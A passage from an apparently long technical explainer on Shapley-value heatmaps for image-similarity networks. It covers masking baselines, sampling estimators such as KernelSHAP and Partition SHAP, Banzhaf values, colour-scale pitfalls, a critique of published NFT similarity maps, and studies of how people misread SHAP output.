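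More recent papers differ on how far this solves the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. In its examples, vision transformers still classified pictures correctly after losing patches, while ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. Sridhar and colleagues are less optimistic. In their example, a vision transformer detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. They also tested a transformer with attention masking on medical images and found that a much simpler remedy often left less bias than the masking did.

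Their remedy applies a linear correction to the network's outputs without changing the network itself. They fit the correction so that a masked picture gets the same class as the complete one, then measure bias by how much masking changes the frequency of each predicted class. Because the correction is fitted for nearly the same goal that the bias measure tests, it has an advantage over attention masking. The correction also needs class outputs, which an image-similarity network lacks. A version for embeddings would pull each masked picture's embedding towards that of the complete picture, and so could erase some of the differences that Shapley values are meant to measure.

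*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses attention masking to compute Shapley values for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each sampled set S, the method masks the tokens of all players outside S and records the probability of each possible answer. The same procedure should work for a transformer-based image-similarity network, with the similarity score in place of the answer probabilities.

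### When two hidden pictures match each other

Joint masking causes a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers. If both pictures have the same grey baseline, they become identical when every region is hidden, and so do their embeddings. The baseline score v(∅) is then 1, the highest possible cosine similarity. By efficiency, the attributions sum to v(N) − 1, which cannot be positive however well the pictures match.

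In the simplest case, each picture is a single region and the complete pictures score 0.74. When both pictures are grey, the score is 1. Revealing either one might lower it to 0.30, and revealing the other then raises it to 0.74. Each picture's value is the average of −0.70 and +0.44, which is −0.13, so both pictures come out blue although they match well. These values are correct for this game, but they explain why the pair is less alike than two identical blanks, and people rarely want to know that.

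Any baseline shared by both pictures, such as black or white, makes v(∅) equal to 1. Deleting transformer tokens doesn't help either, because many vision transformers have an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. If only that token is left, every picture has the same embedding and v(∅) is again 1. Baniecki and colleagues avoid the problem because their empty picture and empty caption pass through different encoders.

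Blurring each picture separately produces two different blurred pictures, but they may still be similar. If the complete pair scores 0.74 and the blurred pair 0.60, the attributions add up to only the 0.14 difference. No region gets credit for the 0.60, even though it may reflect a real match in colour or composition. A heavier blur won't necessarily lower that score, because strong blurring turns any picture into a nearly uniform patch, and a network can score two uniform patches as very similar.

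Another option is to fill the hidden regions of the two pictures with patches from two unrelated catalogue pictures, and average over many such pairs. The baseline score is then the typical similarity of a random pair. If that is 0.20, the attributions add up to 0.54 and explain why these two pictures are more alike than two chosen at random. This comparison is more natural for visual search, but the method has the drawbacks of borrowed patches described above.

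One-sided masking avoids the guaranteed score of 1 because the query image stays whole, but the baseline score still depends on what replaces the hidden regions. If the match scores 0.74 and the query image scores 0.10 against a grey picture, 0.64 is left to divide among the regions. If the replacement is instead a blurred copy of the retrieved image, which scores 0.55 against the query, only 0.19 is left. Without the baseline score, a reader can't tell how much of the similarity a heatmap covers.

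### Baselines that ask for a comparison

Every attribution is relative to a baseline, so one can choose the baseline to answer a particular question. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with two pictures of guitar players. Without a background image, their Search Activation Map highlights the guitar, which explains why the retrieved image is a good match in general. When they use the second-best search result, a picture of a guitar, as the background, the map highlights the player instead, which explains why the retrieved image ranks above that picture.

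The reason is visible in the formula for the Search Activation Map, which subtracts the background's features b from those of the retrieved image y at each position. If the score is a dot product of averaged features, the values add up to

$$\sum_{h,w}\phi_{(h,w)}=\langle\mathrm{GAP}(x),\mathrm{GAP}(y)\rangle-\langle\mathrm{GAP}(x),\mathrm{GAP}(b)\rangle$$

The map divides the difference between the scores of the best and second-best results. If these scores are 0.80 and 0.74, it divides only 0.06. Features that both results share add equally to both scores, so they cancel out in the difference.

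An object that appears in both pictures may not cancel out in the map, because the subtraction compares the same position in each. If the guitar is on the left in the retrieved image and on the right in the background picture, the left side gets a positive value for the guitar and the right side a negative one. The total is correct, but the map makes two places look important when neither affects the ranking. Contrastive baselines are therefore easiest to interpret when the pictures have similar layouts, as passport photographs and many product photographs do.

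The guitar example is only an illustration. It replaces positions in a feature map, whereas replacing pixels would paste squares of one photograph into another. Hamilton and colleagues' measured comparisons used blurred backgrounds for most methods and average colours for the rest, so they don't show how reliable contrastive maps are.

### Should the visible regions determine the baseline?

There is a long-running dispute about whether the replacement for a hidden region should depend on what is still visible. Let z be a random picture from the catalogue, and let (y_S, z_{N∖S}) be the retrieved image with its hidden regions taken from z. Independent filling uses any z, whereas conditional filling uses only those that agree with y in the visible regions:

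$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(x,(y_S,z_{N\setminus S}))\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{con}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(x,(y_S,z_{N\setminus S}))\,\big|\,z_S=y_S\bigr]$$

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend independent filling on causal grounds. They argue that to find out what a model's output depends on, one should intervene on an input and leave the others as they are, so the visible inputs should not affect what replaces the hidden ones. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that independent filling tests the model on inputs unlike any real data, where its behaviour may be meaningless.

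Suppose half of the photographs in a catalogue show a handbag with a logo next to it, and the other half show neither. For a given query, the network gives a similarity score of 0.9 to any picture with the logo and 0.3 to any picture without it. The bag does not affect the score. The retrieved image shows both the bag and the logo.

| Visible regions | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
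| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Logo only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bag only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two methods differ only when the bag is visible and the logo is hidden. Independent filling restores the logo half the time, so the average score is 0.6. Conditional filling always restores it, because every photograph with the bag also has the logo. Independent filling therefore gives the logo 0.3 and the bag 0, while conditional filling gives each 0.15, even though the network never uses the bag.

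Now take another network that responds to the bag but not the logo, and gives every photograph in the catalogue the same score as the previous network did. Independent filling gives the whole 0.3 to the bag, but conditional filling again gives 0.15 to each region. Conditional filling can't distinguish the two networks because it uses only combinations that occur in the catalogue, and the networks agree on those.

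This favours independent filling for anyone who wants to know whether a network relies on the logo. But the evidence comes entirely from pictures that never occur in the catalogue, such as a logo without a bag, and the example assumed that the network handles them sensibly. Jain and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show that a real network may not. Conditional filling avoids such pictures and suits anyone who instead wants to know which visible regions help predict the score the complete picture would get.

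Of the common baselines, a flat colour is a simple form of independent filling, because it is the same whatever is visible. Inpainting approximates conditional filling, and its accuracy depends on how well the inpainting model has learned which things appear together. Blur is neither, because it is computed from the hidden region itself, so some of the hidden content still reaches the similarity model.

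Under joint masking, an inpainting model used for conditional filling could draw on the visible parts of only one image or of both. If it used both, it might copy objects from the query image into the hidden parts of the retrieved image. The similarity score would then rise before any of the retrieved image's own content was visible, and the regions that really match would get less credit.

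## Estimating the values with a limited number of model runs

An image divided into 50 regions has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible sets of visible regions. A network that scored 1,000 masked images a second would need more than 35,000 years to score them all, so estimators score only a small sample. Hamilton and colleagues allowed 5,000 model runs for their 50 superpixels, enough to cover about one in every 225 billion sets.

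The common estimators differ in how they choose the sets. One of them, Partition SHAP, also estimates a different quantity, so its map can differ from the others' even with unlimited runs.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. It shuffles the regions, starts with all of them hidden, reveals them one at a time in the shuffled order and records how much each one changes the score. A region's estimate is its average change over M shuffles:

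$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bigl[v(P_i^k\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^k)\bigr]$$

Here $P_i^k$ is the set of regions that come before region i in shuffle k. The estimate uses most scores twice, as the score after one region appears and as the score before the next. The fully hidden and fully visible pictures are the same in every shuffle and need scoring only once, so each shuffle of 50 regions takes 49 new runs, and 5,000 runs are enough for 102 shuffles.

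The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate has a random error of typical size σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the region's change from one shuffle to the next. Suppose the values of a retrieved image's regions sum to 0.64, as in the earlier example with a grey baseline, so that the average value is about 0.013. If σ is 0.05, the typical error after 102 shuffles is 0.005, more than a third of the average value. The strongest regions would stand out, but the order of the weaker ones would be mostly noise. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

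### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the estimation into a regression. It draws random sets of visible regions, scores the picture for each set, and looks for one number per region such that the baseline score plus the numbers for the visible regions comes as close as possible to the observed score. With n regions, the values minimise

$$\sum_{S}\omega(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \omega(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

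subject to the condition that they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The sum covers every set except the empty and the full one, and ω(S) is the kernel that gives the method its name. If the regression uses all of these sets, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the earlier picture with two regions, region A alone raised the score by 0.5, region B alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.7. Without the condition on the sum, the best fit would be 0.5 and 0.1. The condition requires the values to add up to 0.7, so the regions must share another 0.1. Because the kernel gives both single-region sets the same weight, the squared error is smallest when they share it equally, which gives the Shapley values, 0.55 and 0.15.

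*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that KernelSHAP's solution, like the random-order estimate, is a weighted sum of sampled scores. With KernelSHAP, though, every score contributes to the estimate for every region.

The kernel gives the most weight to sets in which almost all regions are hidden or almost all are visible. If an image is divided into 50 regions and the software samples sets in proportion to the kernel, 27% of the masked pictures show five regions or fewer. These nearly empty pictures are the least like ordinary photographs, so a good part of the fit depends on scores that may mostly reflect the baseline.

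The KernelSHAP software was designed for tables of data, where each column is a feature. To use it on superpixels, one can pass it a row of 50 ones, a background row of 50 zeros, and a function that converts any row of ones and zeros into a masked picture and returns the similarity score. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number of runs is 2n + 2,048 for n regions, or 2,148 for 50 regions.

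Another default can change the map far more. Since version 0.47.0, the software has selected only the ten most important features unless the user changes the setting. With 50 superpixels, 40 get a value of zero, and the other ten share the whole difference between the full score and the baseline score. The map would therefore look clean and focused even if the network used the entire picture.

### Partition SHAP and the Owen value

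Partition SHAP starts with large blocks and divides them only where this seems worthwhile. SHAP's image masker, the component that hides parts of a picture, prepares a hierarchy of rectangles by cutting the picture horizontally and vertically. According to *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), each cut halves a rectangle along its longest side, down to single pixels if the budget allows.

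Suppose the score is 0.10 with the retrieved image hidden, 0.50 with only its left half visible, 0.20 with only its right half visible, and 0.74 with the whole image visible. The left half adds 0.40 if it appears first and 0.54 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.47. The same calculation gives the right half 0.17, and the two values sum to 0.64, which is 0.74 minus 0.10.

The software then cuts the left half in two and repeats the calculation, once with the right half hidden and once with it visible. It never tests the left half against only a part of the right half. Let T be a block made up of T₁ and T₂, let Q be the set of regions already visible, and let region i lie in T₁. Rashid and colleagues write the recursion as

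$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

When the software stops dividing a block, it spreads the block's contribution, v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q), evenly over its pixels. If it divides every block down to the individual regions, the result is the Owen value (named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen), which is the Shapley average taken only over orders in which the members of each block appear consecutively.

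The restriction greatly reduces the number of model runs. Each cut takes two runs and leaves four smaller problems, because each half has to be examined with the other half hidden and with it visible. One level of cuts takes 2 runs, two levels take 10 and three take 42. Exact Owen values for an 8 × 8 grid, which needs six levels, take 2,730 runs, plus two for the fully hidden and fully visible pictures. Exact Shapley values for the same grid would take 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 18 billion billion.

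SHAP's documentation describes the number of model runs as quadratic in the number of features, while Rashid and colleagues describe it as exponential in the depth of the hierarchy. Both are right, because each additional level doubles the number of blocks and roughly quadruples the number of runs. The exact calculation for single pixels in a 224 × 224 picture would still take more than a billion runs.

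The software therefore limits the number of runs. The default in SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for this method, is 500. If the software divided the image evenly, 500 runs would complete only four levels of cuts, giving 16 squares of 56 × 56 pixels. The 5,000 runs in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments would complete six levels, giving squares of 28 × 28 pixels, somewhat smaller than their superpixels. In practice, the software always picks the block with the largest weighted effect on the score to cut next, so it divides the areas that most affect the score more finely than the rest.

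Prioritizing blocks by their overall effect can hide details that cancel out. If one part of a block raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the block has little overall effect and goes to the back of the queue. If the model runs are used up before its turn, the map shows the block as neutral, although it contains a strong match and a strong mismatch.

### What the hierarchy changes in the map

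SHAP's image tutorial uses Partition SHAP with 500 model runs, so it estimates Owen values rather than Shapley values. The two are identical for linear models, so Partition SHAP's hierarchy of image regions does not change the exact values when the score is a plain dot product of averaged features. Cosine similarity is not linear, so the hierarchy can affect the map for most image-similarity networks.

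Suppose a photograph contains three identical logos, two on the left and one on the right, and the score rises from 0 to 1 as soon as any of them is visible. Each logo has a Shapley value of 1/3, because each is equally likely to appear first. Partition SHAP first cuts the picture into left and right halves and gives each half 1/2. It then divides the left half's value between its two logos, which get 1/4 each, while the logo on the right gets the full 1/2. The map would show that logo twice as strongly as the others, even though all three have the same effect on the score. Cropping the photograph could move the first cut and make a different logo stand out.

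Owen values still add up to the correct total, but interchangeable regions are no longer guaranteed to get equal values. The calculation also leaves out most of the sets of regions that a Shapley value is based on. In an example with eight regions from Rashid and colleagues, the Owen value of one region depends on 8 of the 128 possible sets of the other regions.

SHAP's developers present the grouping as an advantage when features belong together, because the group's total does not depend on how its members behave when separated. This argument is reasonable for the parts of a single object, but it does not justify cutting a photograph down the middle, which may separate a handbag from its strap and group the strap with a piece of wall. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an example notebook, adds that the exact, permutation and partition methods give the same answer with unlimited runs. This holds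 when they all use the same hierarchy, so their agreement would not show that the hierarchy suits the picture.

Rashid and colleagues build the hierarchy from the picture itself. They begin with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring areas with the lowest value of

$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where the colour term adds up the squared ranges of the red, green and blue channels. Areas of even colour and compact shape merge early, so the cuts tend to follow the outlines of objects. The estimator is otherwise the same as in Partition SHAP.

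They compared their hierarchy with rectangular cuts at 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. The most useful comparison for judging convergence uses an artificial model whose output is the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible. This model is linear, so both hierarchies would reach the same values with unlimited runs, and any difference comes from the limited number of runs. Their hierarchy did better at all three run counts. It also usually did better on real image classifiers, although with ResNet-50 the rectangular cuts were slightly ahead on one of the four measures.

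Two of those measures compare the map with the outline of the object, which favours maps that highlight the object even if the network responds to the background. In a study, 20 participants ranked the new maps first in 51% of cases and the rectangular ones first in 6%, but how helpful people find a map doesn't establish its accuracy. None of the experiments involved similarity scores.

### Reusing embeddings

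Comparing two embeddings takes very little computation, so reusing embeddings makes it possible to get many masked scores with almost no extra computation. With one-sided masking, the query image never changes, so it needs only one embedding. An explanation with 5,000 masked copies of the retrieved image takes 5,001 embeddings, whereas software that processes both images on every run would compute 10,000. Random-order sampling and KernelSHAP can choose their sets without looking at the scores, so the same 5,000 embeddings can also be used to explain why the retrieved image matches other queries. Partition SHAP benefits less because it uses the scores for one particular query to decide where to cut next.

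Joint masking saves even more model runs. If the software makes 2,000 masked copies of each picture, it needs 4,000 embeddings. It can then compare every copy of one picture with every copy of the other, which gives 4 million scores. For embeddings of 768 numbers, this takes about 3 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do quickly.

The 4 million scores contain less information than 4 million independent samples would, because each masked copy appears in 2,000 of them. If masking the query image hardly affected the score, for example, the 2,000 comparisons with any one copy of the retrieved image would all give nearly the same result. Baniecki and colleagues prove that reusing the copies does not bias the error measure minimised by FIxLIP, their method for explaining the similarity of a picture and a caption. The measure's variance is of the same order as with about 2,000 independent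 pairs in the worst case, and as low as with 4 million in the best case.

In tests, model runs for FIxLIP took less than a twentieth of the time they took for an estimator without reuse. Computing the whole explanation was only about five times faster, because sampling the masks and fitting the regression also take time.

### Weighted Banzhaf values

To compare every masked picture with every masked caption, the software has to choose the two masks independently. FIxLIP does this by giving each image patch and each piece of text the same probability p of being visible, as if it tossed a biased coin for each one. The quantity that corresponds to this sampling is the weighted Banzhaf value:

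$$\beta_i^{(p)}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in the score when region i appears and each other region is visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, every set of other regions has the same weight, and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. FIxLIP also estimates a value for each pair of players.

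Shapley weights do not separate as easily. They depend on the total number of visible regions across both inputs, so the number visible in one input affects how much weight each mask of the other should get. Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether these weights can be factored into independent distributions for the two inputs. This problem may be avoidable for single regions, because the Shapley value equals the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1. One could draw several values of p, combine all the masks made with the same p, and average the results. This would give fewer scores than combining all the masks at once.

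Setting p above 0.5 also lets Baniecki and colleagues give heavily masked inputs less weight. With 50 regions and p = 0.7, nearly all masked pictures show between 25 and 45 regions, and the nearly empty pictures that carry so much weight in KernelSHAP almost never occur. This would be especially useful when both pictures have the same grey baseline, because the sample would hardly ever include the pair of blank pictures, which scores 1.

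Banzhaf values, however, generally do not sum to v(N) − v(∅). In the picture with three logos, each logo has an ordinary Banzhaf value of 1/4, the probability that the other two are hidden. The total is 3/4, although the logos together raise the score by 1. A map of Banzhaf values can show which regions matter more than others, but it doesn't divide up the score. The values also depend on p. At p = 0.7, each logo would get only 0.09, because another logo is usually visible already.

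These are the budgets in the main experiments:

| Source | Method | Budget per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP, one picture masked | 5,000 runs |
| Hamilton and colleagues | KernelSHAP for pairs of superpixels, both pictures masked | 20,000 samples |
| Rashid and colleagues | Owen values for classifiers and other vision models | 100, 500 or 1,000 runs |
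| Baniecki and colleagues | FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 2¹⁷ (131,072) scores |
| Baniecki and colleagues | FIxLIP with weighted Banzhaf values | 2²¹ (2,097,152) scores |

The two FIxLIP budgets took roughly the same time. With an even split, about 1,450 masked versions of the picture and 1,450 of the caption are enough to produce 2²¹ scores.

### Checking for sampling error

One can measure sampling error by running the estimator several times with different random seeds, which determine the sets it draws. The standard deviation of a region's value across ten maps of the same pair shows how far off a single map is likely to be. If a region is red in six maps and blue in four, its colour in any one of them means little. Averaging the ten maps also reduces the error to about a third of that of a single map.

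Checking that the values add up correctly doesn't show whether each one is accurate. In random-order sampling, the changes in every shuffle sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the total is exact even after a single shuffle. KernelSHAP constrains the values to have the same total. Hamilton and colleagues report a discrepancy of 0.00 for Kernel SAM, which confirms that the total is right, but the individual values could still be inaccurate.

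Repeating Partition SHAP with new seeds is a weak check on its accuracy, because its source code uses random numbers only to decide which block goes first when two have equal priority. Ten repeats can therefore produce identical maps that are all too coarse. A better test is to raise the budget, for example from 500 model runs to 1,000 and then 2,000, and see whether the map changes. Shifting the cuts by a few pixels would also show how much the map depends on the hierarchy.

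By default, KernelSHAP selects ten superpixels, and the selection may change with the seed, so a superpixel can be bright in one map and blank in the next. This is another reason to change the default before comparing seeds. Repeating the runs with new seeds cannot reveal a problem with the baseline, because every run uses the same one.

### Learned estimators

Running the model thousands of times per result is impractical for a site that explains millions of search results. Learned estimators move most of the computation into training, where a second network learns to predict all of an input's Shapley values in one pass.

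FastSHAP trains this network with KernelSHAP's regression. For a random input and a random set S of visible regions, the predicted values of those regions should sum to v(S) − v(∅), and training reduces the squared error. The predictions for all the regions may still not add up to the right total. One correction is to spread the gap equally over them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler version called SimSHAP. At each training step, it draws a few sets, computes a rough estimate of the Shapley values from their scores, and adjusts the network to move its prediction toward that estimate. Each estimate is noisy but right on average, so the noise tends to cancel over many inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that SimSHAP is orders of magnitude faster than conventional sampling, with comparable accuracy, on tabular data and images.

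SimSHAP was developed for models with a single input. A version for similarity scores would have to take in both pictures, since the same region can matter for one query and not for another, and its training data would have to cover a wide range of pairs. It would also need retraining whenever the similarity network changed. Its errors would be harder to detect than sampling error, because the trained SimSHAP network returns the same output each time it is run on the same pair. The only direct check is to compare its predictions with long sampling runs on some of the pairs, including unusual ones such as two unrelated products with a high score. Those are the pairs for which someone is most likely to want an explanation and the training data is likely to be sparsest.

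## Reading the heatmap

On most heatmaps, red marks positive values, blue marks negative ones, and regions with a value of zero have no colour. A value of 0.16 means revealing the region in place of the baseline raised the similarity score by 0.16 on average, and −0.16 means it lowered the score by that amount.

The values are in the same units as the similarity score and add up to v(N) − v(∅), the pair's score minus its baseline score. The amount of red is therefore a poor guide to how alike two pictures are. If a pair scores 0.30 and its baseline score is 0.05, the values for its regions add up to 0.25. For a pair that scores 0.90 with a baseline score of 0.88, they add up to only 0.02, although its similarity score is three times as high.

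Red can also fall on areas that look empty. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, an online tutorial, quotes an example from SHAP's documentation in which the blank middle of a handwritten zero is important for recognising the digit. Likewise, a plain white background can raise the similarity of two product photographs if replacing it with the baseline would make them look less alike.

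A region with no colour has little average effect on the similarity score. The network may not respond to it, or the region may look much like its baseline. The region may also have large effects that cancel out, because it raises the score in some orderings of the regions and lowers it in others.

### Why a region turns blue

It is tempting to read blue as "the network ignored this". The earlier example with cosine similarity shows why that is wrong. The query's embedding is (1, 0), the two regions of the retrieved image contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is 0.707 with both visible. With the baseline score set to 0, the two orders work out as follows:

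| Order | Change when (1, 0) appears | Change when (0, 1) appears |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.707 − 1 = −0.293 |
| (0, 1) first | 0.707 − 0 = 0.707 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.854 | −0.146 |

The region (0, 1) is blue because it turns the embedding away from the query. If the network did not respond at all to this region, the region's vector would be (0, 0) and its value would be 0. A weaker response of (0, 0.5) gives −0.053, and a stronger one of (0, 2) gives −0.276. All of these vectors are orthogonal to the query, so the blue deepens only because the network responds more strongly to the region.

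A region that partly matches the query can still be blue. Suppose (0.2, 1) replaces (0, 1), so that the region has a positive dot product with the query. It raises the score by 0.196 if it appears first, but lowers it by 0.232 if it appears second, because the other region already matches the query perfectly. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.018, so it would be almost colourless on the map even though it changes the score by about 0.2 in either order.

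The colour also depends on the query. If the query's embedding is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), the original regions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get 0.5. The region that was blue is now as red as the other, although the retrieved image hasn't changed.

Some blue in the heatmap is due to the choice of baseline. Suppose the query shows a bag against a grey wall and the retrieved image shows the same bag against a red curtain. A grey baseline happens to resemble the wall, so revealing the curtain replaces a patch that matches the query with one that doesn't. The curtain may therefore be strongly blue, but it would be close to colourless if the baseline were the same red.

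### How the drawing changes the impression

SHAP's image plot chooses its colour scale automatically. In a copy of the plotting code hosted by Snyk, a software-security company, the limits are set for each picture at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values, with full red at plus that number and full blue at minus it. In a 224 × 224 picture, about 50 pixels at most can lie beyond those limits. The scale is symmetrical, so zero is always colourless, but full red might stand for 0.2 in one map and 0.002 in the next.

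If no region matters much and the sampling error is about 0.005, the software stretches that error across the whole colour scale and draws bright patches of red and blue, which makes a weak map look strong. A colour bar helps only if people read the numbers on it.

SHAP's documentation lists no setting for fixing the maximum of the scale. A user proposed one in *introduce max_val parameter in image plot* after trying to show how the explanation of a single picture changed during training. The scale changed with every plot, so the sequence of maps made no sense visually. The same problem affects anyone who compares the maps for the first and tenth search results.

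A shared scale has drawbacks too. InterpretML, another explanation package, draws heatmaps of how pairs of columns in a table jointly affect a prediction, and it used to scale each one separately. *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps* reports that many users overestimated weak effects when every plot had bright colours, and that some spent a long time on differences of about 0.05. The developers switched to one scale for all plots, but then acknowledged that it could hide real detail. For similarity maps, one solution is to draw each map twice, once on a fixed scale for comparing image pairs and once on its own scale for detail.

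Some software doesn't always show zero as white. DIANNA, a package that can draw heatmaps over pictures, uses a blue-white-red colour map that by default covers the full range of the supplied values, so white marks the midpoint of that range. If the values run from −0.02 to 0.30, white falls at 0.14, and a region with a value of 0.05 would be blue although it raised the score.

The two pictures of a pair also need the same color scale. With joint masking, the strongest region might have a value of 0.20 in the retrieved image and 0.02 in the query image. If the software scales each picture to its own maximum, both regions get the same red, and the query image seems to contribute ten times as much as it does. With one-sided masking, a common scale makes the values comparable in size, but the two maps still come from separate games, and their values can add up to different totals.

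A region's size also affects its colour. Partition SHAP spreads a block's value evenly over its pixels, so a 112 × 112 block with a value of 0.20 gets about 0.000016 per pixel, while a 28 × 28 block with a value of 0.05 gets about 0.000064. The small block looks four times as strong even though it contributes a quarter as much. Colouring each region by its total value avoids this, but a large region of moderate value can then dominate the picture because it covers more of the image.

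Smoothing a heatmap hides its regions. ELI5, another explanation package, enlarges heatmaps with a Lanczos filter by default, which blends neighbouring values. A coarse grid becomes soft blobs that can appear to follow an object's outline, although the method tested only whole grid squares. If a square with a value of 0.10 lies next to one with −0.10, blending produces a colourless strip between them, although neither square has a value of zero. On a map with positive and negative values, a Lanczos filter can also overshoot and leave a faint blue rim around an isolated red square. Drawing the region boundaries and leaving the values unsmoothed avoids these problems.

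### Three pairs of NFTs

Lucio La Cava, Davide Costa and Andrea Tagarelli published detailed readings of such maps in *Visually Wired NFTs*. They wanted to trace how NFTs, digital assets whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, borrow from earlier ones. They embedded more than 180,000 images with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled pictures. They did not train it further on NFTs, reasoning that it would then resemble a newcomer to the market. When two NFTs from different collections had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, they treated the one that sold first as an inspiration for the other.

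To explain the scores, La Cava and colleagues resized each image to 512 × 512 pixels, masked regions with a 64 × 64 Gaussian blur and used 10,000 samples per explanation. The blur window is an eighth of the picture's width. They present three pairs, in what they consider increasing order of difficulty for the network:

| Pair | Colours on the maps | Published reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Van Gogh's *A Pair of Shoes* that differ in saturation and contrast | Almost all of the shoes are red | The map explains the strong similarity well |
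| Two pickaxes with nearly the same design but differently coloured heads | Handles and "V" symbols are red, heads are blue | The heads are irrelevant, and SHAP correctly discards the words "Gold" and "Kryptonite" |
| Two warriors, one seen from the front and one in profile, with a similarity of 0.74 | The upper part of one warrior and the torso of the other are red, the katana and the sword are blue | The network captures the concept of a warrior and distinguishes the weapons |

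The shoe maps suggest that sharp detail in the shoes raised the score on average, compared with a blurred version. They don't show that the network recognised shoes, because Van Gogh's brushstrokes and outlines occupy the same pixels. Comparing the painting with a photograph of similar shoes, and with a Van Gogh painting of something else, would help to distinguish the effect of the shoes from that of the painting style.

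The shoe maps may also explain very little of the similarity. Two nearly identical images stay nearly identical after blurring, so their baseline score is probably high. If it were 0.95 and the full score 0.99, the Shapley values would add up to only 0.04, and an automatic colour scale would still make the strongest regions bright red. La Cava and colleagues don't report the baseline score for any of the three pairs.

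The text's interpretation of the pickaxes contradicts the heatmaps. It calls the blue heads "irrelevant features", but the caption defines blue as a negative impact on the predicted similarity. By that definition, revealing the heads lowered the score, whereas irrelevant heads would be colourless. The maps suggest that the heads made the pickaxes less alike, which is consistent with the heads having different colours in the original images.

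Checking whether colour is the reason requires a separate test, because blurring a head to hide it leaves some of its colour in place. One could repaint one head to match the other and recompute the similarity score. The score should rise if the difference in colour makes the embeddings less similar, and stay the same if the heads are irrelevant.

The claim that SHAP correctly gives the words "Gold" and "Kryptonite" no credit is true only if the network didn't use them. If it did, an accurate map would show that, even if a reader thinks words shouldn't matter to visual similarity. Erasing the words, or putting the same word on both pictures, would show whether the score depends on them.

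The maps for the warriors show which areas raised the score, but not which property of those areas mattered. It might be armour, a human torso, dark colours or a style of drawing. Supporting the claim about the concept of a warrior would require other pairs, such as a warrior and a dancer with the same pose and colours, or two warriors drawn in different styles. The claim about the weapons is easier to test. If the network distinguishes a katana from a sword, giving both figures the same weapon should raise the score and remove most of the blue.

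La Cava and colleagues call these explanations qualitative and advise caution in applying their findings about inspiration to matters such as copyright infringement. That caution is justified because three examples can't establish how the network treats the nearly 482,000 links in their 2021 graph, and even a perfect explanation of a similarity score would not show that one artist had seen another's work.

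### How people read SHAP output

Data scientists also misread SHAP plots that are simpler than image heatmaps. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 of them at work and surveyed another 197. Each participant examined predictions of income from census data, using either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to plot directly. All had access to a tutorial. In the survey, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in the explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. The others gave a partial description or repeated the axis label. Those who misunderstood often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. These percentages combine both tools, but SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the additive model.

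Some participants used the plots to justify results that should have worried them. Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which created an artificial jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 people they observed noticed a problem. One participant, using the additive model, said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

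In the survey, Kaur and colleagues also showed some participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 expert and novice data scientists, likewise found that caution and efficiency guided the experts, while curiosity drove the novices.

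Changing scales cause errors in bar charts just as they do in heatmaps. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people, 22 of whom used SHAP. SHAP drew long bars even when every feature had a small effect, and eight participants reported that the inconsistent scales had misled them. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant called incompatible scales a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many others did not notice them.

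In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues found that participants relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Nobody can do this with a photograph, because the viewer sees the shoe or the sword along with its heatmap colour and already has an opinion about whether it should matter.

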